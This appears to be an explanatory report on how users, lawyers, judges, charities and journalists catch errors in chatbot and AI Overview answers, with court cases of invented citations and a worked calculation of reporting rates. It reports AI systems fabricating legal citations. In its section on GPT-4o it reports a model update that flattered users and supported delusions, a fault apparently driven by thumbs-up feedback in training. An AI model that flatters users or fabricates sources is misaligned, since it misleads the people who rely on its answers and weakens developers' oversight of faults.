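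Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on first impressions. Each of 5,151 US adults saw a screenshot of one chatbot exchange about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water the plant every day. Many screenshots also had a label or statement indicating high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

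People rated the right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63. They rated answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62, so a meaningless label affected ratings as much as whether the answer was right. Once the researchers revealed which answers were correct, the different indicators no longer affected trust, and people trusted the right answers far more.

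Participants couldn't look anything up, so the experiment doesn't show whether a low-confidence label would have led them to check another source. In separate interviews, some people said they would use confidence scores to decide how much research to do. But interviewees disagreed about what the scores meant. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

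Other aids have had mixed results. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that links each claim in an answer about academic research to the evidence for it. People who used it trusted the language model less, but how much they relied on its text did not change significantly. They had limited time and an unfamiliar tool to learn, which may explain why several edited very little. In a 2025 experiment by Bo and colleagues, cited by Warren and colleagues, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

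Making answers easier to check is a more promising approach. Warren and colleagues cite evidence that people engage more with sources when the relevant text opens inside the answer than when they have to follow a link to another site. Their interviewees also wanted to see the exact passage an answer relied on. Showing that passage would make it easier to check whether the source supports the answer, but not whether the source itself is true.

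### Checking when errors are rare

The chatbots in these experiments were wrong about half the time, and real ones are usually wrong less often. People may become less alert as errors get rarer. If so, the experiments overstate the share of errors people catch in ordinary use.

There is good evidence of this in other kinds of work. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested people who had to pick out a particular kind of case from a series. They missed a larger share of these targets when targets were rarer. In one study where 10% of the cases were targets, the average participant missed 51.1% of them. Participants at least looked at every case, whereas a chatbot user can skip the check altogether.

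Better AI can also make people try less hard. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them AI recommendations of randomly varied quality. According to the abstract published by the Innovation Growth Lab, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés and assessed them less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. The random assignment makes this strong evidence for the task studied, but assessing a job candidate differs from looking up a fact.

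The evidence on chatbots and AI search is weaker. Reeves reports that in the Ipsos survey, about a quarter of people who used Google's AI Mode once a month finished their search there without going to another site, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Regular use may make people complacent, or people who already trust AI Mode may use it more. Yazan and colleagues found no decline in visits to other sources over their six questions. But six questions are too few to form a habit, and participants did not learn which answers had been wrong.

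Checking less often can be sensible when errors are rare. If one answer in ten is wrong, a person has to check about ten answers to find one mistake, compared with about a hundred if one in a hundred is wrong. The extra work might be worth it for a medicine dose or the text of a bronze plaque, but not for a pub quiz.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot gets 10% of answers wrong, people check 30% of answers, and checking a wrong answer reveals the error 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 would be wrong. People would catch 24 of these and believe the other 76.

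| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Share of answers checked | Errors caught | Errors believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 24 | 76 |
| 90 | 10% | 7 | 83 |
| 20 | 10% | 2 | 18 |

If the chatbot improves only slightly and people become much less vigilant, as in the second row, they believe more errors than before. Something like this may have happened to the recruiters. A large improvement more than makes up for lost vigilance, because people can't believe more errors than the chatbot makes.

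Even then, the number of errors caught falls faster than the number made. From the first row to the last, errors made fall by a factor of five and errors caught by a factor of about fifteen. Users are much better off, but the developer gets far fewer complaints that could reveal the remaining faults.

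## Invented court citations and the people who find them

If a lawyer cites a case that a chatbot made up, the other side gains by exposing it, and the judge can punish whoever signed the document. In most of the experiments on checking, by contrast, people had little to lose by believing a chatbot, and nobody was trying to prove them wrong. Courts around the world have dealt with more than 2,300 filings that contained material made up by chatbots.

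### How a made-up case gets into a filing

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. A US citation gives the location of a decision. For example, "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" means that a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, should begin on page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. Language models have learned from so many citations that they get the format right. But the numbers for a particular case are arbitrary, so a model can't deduce them from the format, and it may supply plausible numbers for a case that never happened.

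The names of invented cases can be just as plausible. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit disciplined two immigration lawyers and listed several invented cases from their firm's briefs, including "Lay v. Holder" (2013), "Hernandez v. Sessions" (2017) and "Garcia v. Garland" (2023). Immigrants who appeal to this court name the US attorney general as their opponent, and each of these invented cases has the right attorney general for its year.

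At that firm, unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments, and no licensed lawyer read the cases they cited. The firm said it had banned AI, so neither lawyer had suspected that it had been used. Other lawyers have used chatbots because they were short of time or lacked access to a good legal database.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their firm's database subscription was limited. Their response relied first on *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly an Eleventh Circuit decision about how a bankruptcy affects the time limit for suing.

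Avianca's lawyers challenged the citations, and Judge Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the decisions. They filed what looked like copies, but ChatGPT had written those too, with more invented citations in them. The copies couldn't confirm that the cases existed because they came from the same source as the citations.

The court then asked the Eleventh Circuit's clerk, who confirmed that nobody named Varghese had been a party to such a case there since 2010, when that circuit's current electronic filing system began (Castel, 2023, *Order to Show Cause*). A hasty search could have misled someone, because a real but unrelated case from 2008 is called *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*.

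At least six of the cited decisions did not exist. In June 2023 Castel dismissed Mata's claim as too late and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He found they had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after others questioned them. *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), the order imposing the fine, also required them to write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

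### A government lawyer's brief in 2026

Derence Fivehouse was suing the US Department of Defense over a change in the medication its health programme covers. In December 2025 he asked the court to consider additional documents. Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer with a 30-year career, filed a brief opposing the request. Fivehouse replied that the brief misdescribed earlier decisions and contained made-up quotations.

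Judge Robert Numbers compared the brief with the decisions and agreed. His order in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, 2026) goes through eight faulty passages citing three decisions. All three decisions were real, so anyone who only looked up their names would have found nothing wrong. In one passage, Renfer had put "mere allegations" and "must have considered" in quotation marks, but neither phrase appears in the decision he cited. Another passage cited page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295.

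Renfer first blamed a clerical error, saying he had filed an unfinished draft. At a hearing in March 2026, he read a statement that did not mention AI, and he did not admit using it until Numbers took him through the false passages. He said he had accidentally saved another document over his draft on 22 December and panicked. Numbers did not believe this account, since the brief was not due until 30 December.

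The Justice Department fired Renfer the next day, according to news reports that the order cites. Judge Numbers gave him a public reprimand but no fine, because losing his job had already cost him far more than the usual fine would.

The order also notes that Renfer's legal arguments were valid. This probably made the errors harder to spot, because a judge who knew the law would have found nothing odd in the brief's conclusions. Numbers asked what would have happened if nobody had noticed them, and pointed out that some judges don't have time to check every citation.

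### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started a public database of these decisions in April 2025. It covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. The database listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By late November 2026 it listed 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

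The total has grown partly because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. If these cases are grouped by decision date, the other 944 date from before 2026, yet the database contained only 690 cases two weeks before the year began.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI models for the decline during 2026. That is plausible, but the counts for later quarters may still rise as he finds more decisions. Models may also be making subtler mistakes that fewer people notice.

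Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's 1,492 US cases in October 2026. People representing themselves had filed the material in 885 of them (59%) and lawyers in 587 (39%). Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. These figures do not show which group is more careless, because nobody knows how many filings each prepares with AI.

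The database does not record who noticed each error, so that information has to come from individual decisions. Opponents flagged the errors by Mata's lawyers and Renfer. In another case, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that Tenth Circuit judges found the problem in their own review of a brief containing seven invented cases. These examples do not show what share of errors each group finds.

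The database also doesn't show how many errors everyone misses. Its 2,334 cases could be 80% of about 2,900 bad filings or 2% of about 117,000. Charlotin told Robert that there were not "that many cases, all things considered". Matthew Lee, a barrister whose UK tracker reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October 2026, told the *Guardian* that there could be far more, since lower courts leave many of their rulings unpublished. To settle this disagreement, somebody would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings.

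### A reliable record and a claim that is easy to look up

People can easily expose an invented case when they have a record of real cases that AI does not write and a citation that leads to an exact place in it. Anyone who looks up *Varghese* in a complete record can find out within minutes that the case does not exist.

People still have to maintain the record. When Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his 2023 order as an example, the two main US legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, copied its text and added links to the fake cases it cited. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) says that both databases removed the text within a few days and replaced it with an image. Both now put warnings on decisions that discuss suspected fake citations, though they have sometimes linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation.

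The problem is harder when a judge unknowingly relies on an invented case. UNC Law Library says that at least one judge has cited such material. Lawyers treat court decisions as reliable sources, so the mistake could spread to anyone who quotes the decision without checking the cases it cites. The losing side may also have to appeal to correct the mistake.

A real case cited for something it does not say takes much longer to check than an invented one. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the lawyers cited a real case to support a point about whether a witness was believable, but the case was about a late request to reopen proceedings. Someone had to read the decision to find this out. The judges warned that such mistakes may do more damage than invented cases in the long run because people are less likely to notice them. They cited a study in which two AI tools made for lawyers gave false or unsupported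 answers to 17% and 33% of questions. The researchers asked those questions in 2024, so current tools may do better.

People without paid databases can often check that a case exists, since many courts publish their decisions online for free. They have a harder time finding out whether later courts have rejected it, and they may not see the warnings on Westlaw and Lexis. Numbers noted that even among people with lawyers, not every client can afford to have someone read every case the other side cites.

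In science, invented references often go uncaught even though good records exist and are easy to search. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the references from 2025 were invented. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. Anyone could have looked up those references, but a scientific paper usually has no opponent who benefits from doing so. This suggests that opponents help catch invented citations, although nobody has audited court filings in the same way to see whether a larger share is caught there.

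### An opponent, a judge and a penalty

Opposing lawyers can catch an invented citation only if they see the document that contains it. A senior prosecutor at England's Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) cited a nonexistent case three times in the written record of her decision to keep prosecuting a child. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), a more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision in April 2026, and the child's lawyers found the error after the CPS disclosed the record in October. The *Guardian* reported that the case apparently came from an AI summary in an internet search. The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error did not affect the outcome.

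Opposing lawyers sometimes fail to notice fake citations. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the government's lawyers did not mention the invented cases in their answer, and both sides asked the court to decide without a hearing. The judges refused, and one of the immigrants' own lawyers discovered the fakes while preparing for the hearing. If the judges had agreed, the fakes might well have gone unnoticed. Opposing lawyers may also be using AI carelessly. Steptoe, a law firm, describes a 2026 dispute in Mississippi in which both sides filed invented citations and the judge removed all four lawyers.

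Judges can catch invented citations that opposing lawyers miss. The *LNU* judges went on to find five citations of nonexistent cases in two other briefs by one of the lawyers. But judges can miss them too. In an earlier extradition case, the CPS put two invented authorities before the High Court, and nobody identified them when the court was deciding whether to allow an appeal, according to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*. A junior lawyer on the CPS side later questioned them, shortly before the other side did.

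Penalties give people a reason to check before they file. Cases involving US lawyers still rose steeply after *Mata*, but AI use probably rose too, and there might have been even more cases without penalties. Penalties can also tempt people to hide a mistake. The *LNU* lawyers called their invented cases typing errors, and the court suspended them for six months and fined them $2,500 each. It said they might have received a lighter punishment if they had admitted using AI and apologised. Numbers cites a public defender who reported her own mistake and was simply allowed to file a corrected document.

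### Health and money questions

Someone who asks a chatbot about the maximum dose of a painkiller meets the first two conditions, because the leaflet in the packet gives the dose and she can read it in a minute. So does someone who asks how much she can pay into a pension before tax, because the tax authority publishes the limit.

Other questions are more like a misdescribed court decision. If she asks whether her chest pain can wait until Monday, or whether to pay off her mortgage before saving for retirement, no single page contains the answer. She would have to work out whether general advice applies to her, and she may not know enough to do that.

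She usually has no opponent either. Nobody else sees the chatbot's answer, and most users rarely open its references.

A pharmacist or financial adviser could check a chatbot's answer, as a judge checks a citation, but only if the user brings it to them. The tax office may question a user's return if she pays too little, but it has less reason to notice if the chatbot's mistake makes her pay too much.

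In court, the penalty also falls on the lawyer who filed the error. Renfer lost his job for failing to check what he gave to the court, so other lawyers have a reason to be more careful. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong dose, she suffers the harm herself and may never connect her illness with the answer.

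## Faults in deployed AI systems that users and journalists reported

Someone who finds a mistake in a chatbot's answer or an AI Overview has to persuade the company that runs the system to fix it, whereas a lawyer who finds an invented case can tell the judge. Companies took days to fix some absurd Overviews in 2024 and an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025, which ordinary users could recognise as faulty. But medical charities had found and reported some misleading health Overviews months before Google removed any of them.

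### Glue on pizza and a rock a day

Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in mid-May 2024. Within about a week, users were posting screenshots of absurd answers. Fortune (2024) reported that one Overview recommended adding an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. Another said that Andrew Jackson, the US president who died in 1845, had graduated from the University of Wisconsin-Madison in 2005. According to GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up*, Overviews also recommended eating a rock a day and said that elephants have two feet.

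Readers could see that these answers were wrong without looking anything up, but explaining the errors took research. Someone traced the glue advice to an 11-year-old Reddit joke that matched it almost word for word, which was possible because the old discussion was still public.

Google said on 24 May that it was taking "swift action", according to *Google tweaking AI Overview after search result gaffes* (2024). It added that many examples came from uncommon queries, and that others were doctored or impossible to reproduce. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2024) says Google immediately blocked one Overview, which called Barack Obama a Muslim, because it broke the company's content policies. By 31 May, about two and a half weeks after the launch, Google had made more than a dozen broader changes.

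Reid's blog post *AI Overviews* gives Google's explanation. Before the launch, Google tested Overviews on typical queries and a share of real searches, and asked people to try to make the system fail. But practically nobody had ever asked Google how many rocks to eat, and the web had little serious material on the question. A geological software company had republished a satirical article about it. The Overview linked to that page and reported its content faithfully, so a reader who checked only whether the source supported the answer would have found no error.

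Google responded by trying to detect nonsensical questions, drawing less on satire, and limiting forum posts in answers where they could mislead people. It also stopped showing Overviews for some queries where they had not been helpful. These changes addressed general causes, so they could also have prevented errors that nobody had reported. There is little independent evidence of how well they worked. On 12 June, *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) still described glue on pizza as a "persistent recommendation" in a photo caption, but a caption is weak evidence that the answer was still appearing.

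Reid also wrote that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an Overview had produced a content policy violation. This figure does not measure factual errors, because the policies cover harmful and obscene material, and an Overview could give a wrong date without violating them.

Some of the most alarming screenshots were fakes. Google said it had never shown the Overviews about leaving dogs in cars or smoking while pregnant, and suggested that people run such searches themselves. That is sensible advice, but failing to reproduce an answer doesn't prove that a screenshot is fake, because Google may have since removed the answer, and Grossman and colleagues found that Overviews can change even between two identical searches.

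The Associated Press also asked Google which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Mary Catherine Aime, a professor who studies fungi, found the Overview mostly correct but missing information that could prevent a fatal mistake. Its advice was to look for puffballs with solid white flesh, which some deadly lookalikes also have. When the reporters asked again on 31 May, after Google had announced its changes, Aime found the new answer different but still "problematic". Most readers would have needed a field guide to notice the problem in either answer.

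### Health summaries that experts had to check

In March 2025, 70 UK health organisations met to discuss Google's AI Overviews. They included the Patient Information Forum, a membership body for people who produce health information. Its resulting report, *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, collected examples of errors the organisations had found in Overviews on their own subjects.

One Overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Pancreatic Cancer UK said the usual recommendation is the opposite, because many patients need such foods to keep their weight up and may otherwise be too weak for treatment. Another Overview answered the query "What is the normal range for liver blood tests" with figures accurate only for adult men. People with serious liver disease can have normal results, so a reader might also have skipped a follow-up appointment because their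 results looked normal.

Opening the links would not necessarily have exposed these errors. Google told Tom's Guide (*"We work to make broad improvements"*) that the pancreatic cancer answer accurately cited Johns Hopkins University and a cancer organisation. If so, a patient who followed the links would have found support for the advice, and would have needed a different source, such as a dietitian or Pancreatic Cancer UK's website, to catch the error.

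An Overview included a claim that the Lullaby Trust, a charity that gives advice on infant sleep, had worked with a company on a baby bed. The charity knew this was false and could find nothing online about such a partnership. A parent who searched would have found no page that confirmed the claim and perhaps none that denied it, so even a good search might not have exposed the error.

The charities presented their report to Google in July 2025, according to the Patient Information Forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*. In December, they publicly urged people to look beyond AI summaries (British Heart Foundation, *Health organisations raise concerns over AI summaries on search engines*). The forum then worked with the *Guardian*, which began publishing its investigation at the start of January 2026. Gizmodo (2026) reports that Google had removed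 the AI Overviews for two queries about liver tests by 11 January.

One of the two was the liver query from the charities' report. Google had therefore had the example for about six months, but it acted within about nine days of the newspaper's first article. Google doesn't comment on individual removals, and it may have made other changes after the July meeting that outsiders couldn't see, but publicity is the obvious explanation for its action on this query.

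Google's correction was also narrow. It removed Overviews for particular phrases rather than for health searches in general, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* adds that slightly reworded versions of the liver queries could still produce an Overview. Google did seem to correct another answer. The *Guardian* had found an Overview that described a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, when it screens for cervical cancer. When Tom's Guide repeated the search, the Overview made that distinction.

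Google disputed much of the criticism. It said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate", and that many of the screenshots were incomplete. It also argued that the right amount of fat depends on the patient. Some of the examples may have been accurate, as Google said, but a list of correct figures can still mislead through what it leaves out. This kind of dispute makes expert complaints slower to resolve than complaints about obvious errors, such as advice to eat glue.

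The MS Society, a multiple sclerosis charity, corrected a Google AI Overview without waiting for Google to act. The Overview had confused two forms of the disease that have different treatments. The charity published a page answering the same question, and the Overview then gave the right answer. But the charity said the error "was only caught by chance" and that it could not keep looking for others.

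Charities may also find it harder to pay for this work. In the Patient Information Forum's *Nearly half of PIF members report misinformation in AI overviews* (2025), more than six in ten of the 62 organisations surveyed said their websites had lost visits since Overviews launched, and one in ten said falling traffic was reducing their income. Organisations worried about Overviews were probably more likely to respond, so these shares may be too high. In November 2026, charities were still asking the UK government for safety standards and monitoring, according to Liver UK (2026).

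### A version of ChatGPT that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon complained that the model praised almost everything they wrote. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions and destructive ideas. Researchers call this tendency to please or agree with the user sycophancy.

The complaints spread on the social network X. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded by 26 April that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. The next day it began restoring the model's previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

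OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company didn't stop the update before release. The model generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to these testers' impressions and released the update.

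User feedback may also have contributed to the fault. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new score probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI also believes several changes together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish data that would let outsiders test it.

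The trial was small, and the users who liked the model in it were a different group from those who later complained in public. A thumbs-up also records only the reaction to a single answer. People may enjoy one compliment but become suspicious after the tenth, especially when they see on X that the chatbot has also called a stranger's bad idea brilliant.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. Outsiders can't easily check these promises because they concern the company's internal process.

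### Faults visible on their face and faults that need a source

| | Absurd Overviews | Health Overviews | Flattering GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Ordinary users | Health charities | Ordinary users |
| What they compared it with | Common knowledge | Medical expertise and guidance | Their sense of a normal reply |
| How the complaint spread | Social media, then news | Report to Google, then the *Guardian* | Social media, then news |
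| Time to first known fix | Under two weeks from launch | About six months from the report to Google | About two days from full release |
| Main change | Limits on questions and sources | Removal for particular queries | Return to the earlier version |

Readers can recognise some faults from the answer alone. They could have noticed the advice to put glue on pizza and the chatbot's flattery even without any encyclopedias. Losing reference sources mainly makes it harder to catch plausible factual errors, such as a wrong diet for a cancer patient or a wrong opening date for a bridge.

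The difference in speed has other causes too. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o within a day, whereas Google had to decide what a good answer about liver tests would be, or whether to give one at all. Flattery also affected a large share of ChatGPT's conversations, so many people complained about the same thing.

A cancer dietitian could see that the advice on fat was wrong without looking anything up. But her knowledge comes from research and guidelines that other people have to keep up to date. If that work stopped, she might not notice until her own knowledge was out of date.

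### Users as auditors

Before chatbots became popular, researchers had already studied how users find faults in software. *Everyday algorithm auditing*, by Shen, DeVos and colleagues, collects 15 cases in which people noticed harmful behaviour while using an ordinary product. In one, users found that Twitter's photo-cropping software tended to keep white faces and cut out Black ones. They posted test images, checked one another's results and looked for other explanations. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it.

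Shen and colleagues give several reasons why a company's own tests miss such problems. Testers may lack the background to recognise them, and people use products in ways nobody planned for. They cite a team that spent months removing racial and gender bias from a program that described pictures, but after its release, users found that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

The first person to notice the problem seems not to have needed a reference source in any of the 15 cases. The users relied on what they already knew or compared one output with another. For example, a Persian speaker saw that Google Translate had turned "condolences" into "congratulations", and a husband found that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's. But Shen and colleagues searched for cases of bias and harm that had already drawn attention, so they would not have found many wrong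 dates. Their research is good evidence that users can find faults that developers miss, but it provides little evidence about plausible factual errors.

### From one user to the developer

The feedback button is the simplest way to report an error, but nobody outside the company sees the complaint. After Google launched AI Overviews in 2024, the office of US Representative Schiff asked the company how many people had used the button to report misleading Overviews and what it did with the reports. The number does not seem to be public.

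Social media lets users compare AI answers and makes faulty ones embarrassing for the company. GZERO Media cites a report in *The Verge* that Google was removing AI Overviews by hand after people posted them. But fake answers also spread there, and a company may remove one notorious answer without fixing what caused it.

Journalists can check whether a complaint is real, find experts to assess it and ask the company for a response. For the health Overviews, they also publicized work that charities had already done. In the GPT-4o case, they had less to investigate because the fault was already widely known. Willison (2025), who writes about language models, mentioned hearing from several journalists who wanted to cover it.

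Courts may become another route for complaints about AI errors. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reported a ruling in June 2026 that could make false Overviews expensive for Google. The Patient Information Forum says the court treated the AI's statements as Google's own. Google challenged the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). A lawsuit is realistic for a person or company harmed by a false statement, but not for someone who merely read a wrong date.

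### Incident databases

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI so that researchers can look for patterns. The AI Incident Database, which relies on public contributions, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs another database. Its entry on the health Overviews, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), is dated 2 January 2026 and draws on a news article, so it recorded a fault that the *Guardian* had already found.

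*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public incident databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered. Outsiders can't analyse the reports that developers keep to themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that relying on the media overrepresents large, English-speaking companies.

The number of recorded AI incidents can rise without AI becoming more dangerous. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the count depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely someone is to report that harm. If use doubles and the other two factors stay the same, the count doubles even though each use is no more likely to cause harm.

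Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and estimated that the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of these must come from three entries that summarise many cases at once, one of which is based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The other entries cover only a handful of individual cases and safety tests. A company's own records can therefore reveal a far larger problem than press reports do.

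Few laws require companies to share such records. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU requires reports of serious incidents involving certain AI systems, but does not require authorities to publish them. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, apply to a few developers of the most advanced models. They cover only events such as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, so a misleading liver test range would not qualify.

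Health errors are especially likely to go unrecorded. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI advice harms someone, no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting the harm. The claim about reporting is too strong if feedback buttons count as a channel. But a complaint to Google does not reach a health authority, and a patient may not realise that the advice caused the harm.

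### Reporting AI flaws like security bugs

Computer security has a more orderly system for reporting faults. Someone who finds a weakness in a program usually reports it privately to the company, which gets time to fix it before the details become public. If the weakness affects several companies, an organisation such as the CERT Coordination Center can help inform them all. Some companies also pay for useful reports.

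Longpre and colleagues want something similar for AI. They compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms ranged from 7 to 53 questions. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Developers told them that fixing a fault requires details such as the model version and how the person reached it, but most forms asked only for the model's name.

Their own system, FLARE-AI, has six required questions and adds others depending on the answers. It produces one standard report, which the user can send to several developers and databases at once. This could help when several models share a fault, as they often do. It also accepts reports of any kind of flaw or incident, whereas many company programmes cover only security weaknesses.

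A shared form would have been of limited help to the health charities, because they had already identified Google as the right company, met with it and given it written examples. Their difficulty was getting Google to act. FLARE-AI could have sent the same examples to other developers and created a record that journalists might have found sooner, but it can't make a company agree that an answer is wrong. Security researchers can often settle such a dispute by demonstrating the attack, but a charity has no equally decisive way to show that an answer lacks context.

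The form is also too much work for most everyday errors, since few people will answer six questions to report a wrong date for a bridge. A button that automatically records the query and answer is more practical for those errors, provided that the company looks for patterns in the reports.

### Whether viral complaints favour the funny over the harmful

One objection to relying on the public to catch AI errors is that people share what amuses them. The glue advice became famous, although few people were likely to follow it. The mushroom answer was more dangerous but much less entertaining, and it took a reporter and a professor to find the problem. Mengesha and colleagues see a similar bias in incident databases, which contain too many sudden, dramatic events and too few slow or widespread harms.

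Funny errors can lead to useful fixes. Google's AI Overviews repeated jokes and satire as fact when they advised people to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. The same weakness could have produced dangerous advice that sounded sensible. After the complaints, Google also put new limits on AI Overviews about health. But better handling of jokes wouldn't prevent errors like the misleading liver test range, which came from a serious medical website.

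Developers don't depend on viral posts to learn about faults, because they also get private feedback from millions of people. That feedback surely includes many faults that never become news, but users can report only what they notice. Suppose 10,000 people see the glue advice, another 10,000 see the misleading liver range, and one in 100 of those who notice a problem reports it. If everyone notices the glue, Google gets about 100 complaints. If only one in 500 knows enough to question the liver range, 20 people notice the problem and Google will probably get no complaints.

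These numbers are invented, but any realistic numbers would also show more reports of faults that people can spot from the answer alone. Some people might give the liver answer a thumbs-up for being clear and quick. Private feedback can therefore correct for the public's preference for funny errors, but not for its failure to notice plausible ones.

Developers can look for unreported errors by having specialists check samples of answers that nobody has complained about. Google's clinicians reviewed the *Guardian*'s examples and could do this too, but Google hasn't said how many other health answers they check or how many of those they find wrong.

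## How much the public catches: a worked calculation

A developer can learn of a wrong answer from a single report, so an error that a million people see can be caught even if nearly all of them miss it. A simple calculation shows which errors the public can catch this way and where losing reference sources makes a difference. The inputs are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic.

### From one viewer to a million

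Suppose *N* people see the same error. Let *c* be the chance that a viewer checks the answer, *s* the chance that her check reaches a source that shows the error, *n* the chance that she then notices it, and *r* the chance that she reports it. The chance that any one viewer produces a report is

*p* = *c* × *s* × *n* × *r*.

If viewers act independently, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

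With *c* = 0.10, *s* = 0.5, *n* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.01, *p* is 0.00025, or one report for every 4,000 viewers. If people check half as often, and their checks reach a useful source half as often, *p* falls to a quarter of that, or one report for every 16,000 viewers.

| People who see the error | Chance of a report | Chance after halving *c* and *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 6% |
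| 10,000 | 92% | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% (about 250 reports) | Nearly 100% (about 62 reports) |

Whatever happens to reference sources, someone will almost certainly report an error that a million people see, and probably nobody will report one that a hundred people see. The decline of those sources matters most for errors with audiences between these sizes. It can also matter for the most widely seen errors, because a company may want more than one complaint before it acts. If the company investigates an answer only after 100 complaints, a drop from 250 reports to 62 would mean that it doesn't investigate.

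A report also does little for the people who have already seen the error. In the first case, 25,000 of the million viewers notice it. After the halving, only 6,250 do. A better feedback button that made people four times as likely to report what they notice would bring the number of reports back to 250, but 18,750 more people would believe the wrong answer than in the first case.

*N* may be smaller than a product's popularity suggests. Small differences in a question's wording can change an AI Overview, so people who ask nearly the same question may not see the same mistake. Perhaps only one person will see an answer about their own mortgage and health.

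When viewers can see the fault in the answer itself, as with the advice to put glue on pizza, *p* is just *n* × *r*, which is 0.005 with the same inputs. At that rate, there is a 39% chance that at least one of a hundred viewers reports the fault.

### Which inputs researchers have measured

Researchers have measured *c* better than the other quantities, but their results vary by setting, from people rarely clicking on cited sources to people checking most questions. A value of 0.10 is plausible for ordinary use. Nobody seems to have recorded every check that a large group of people make on all their AI answers.

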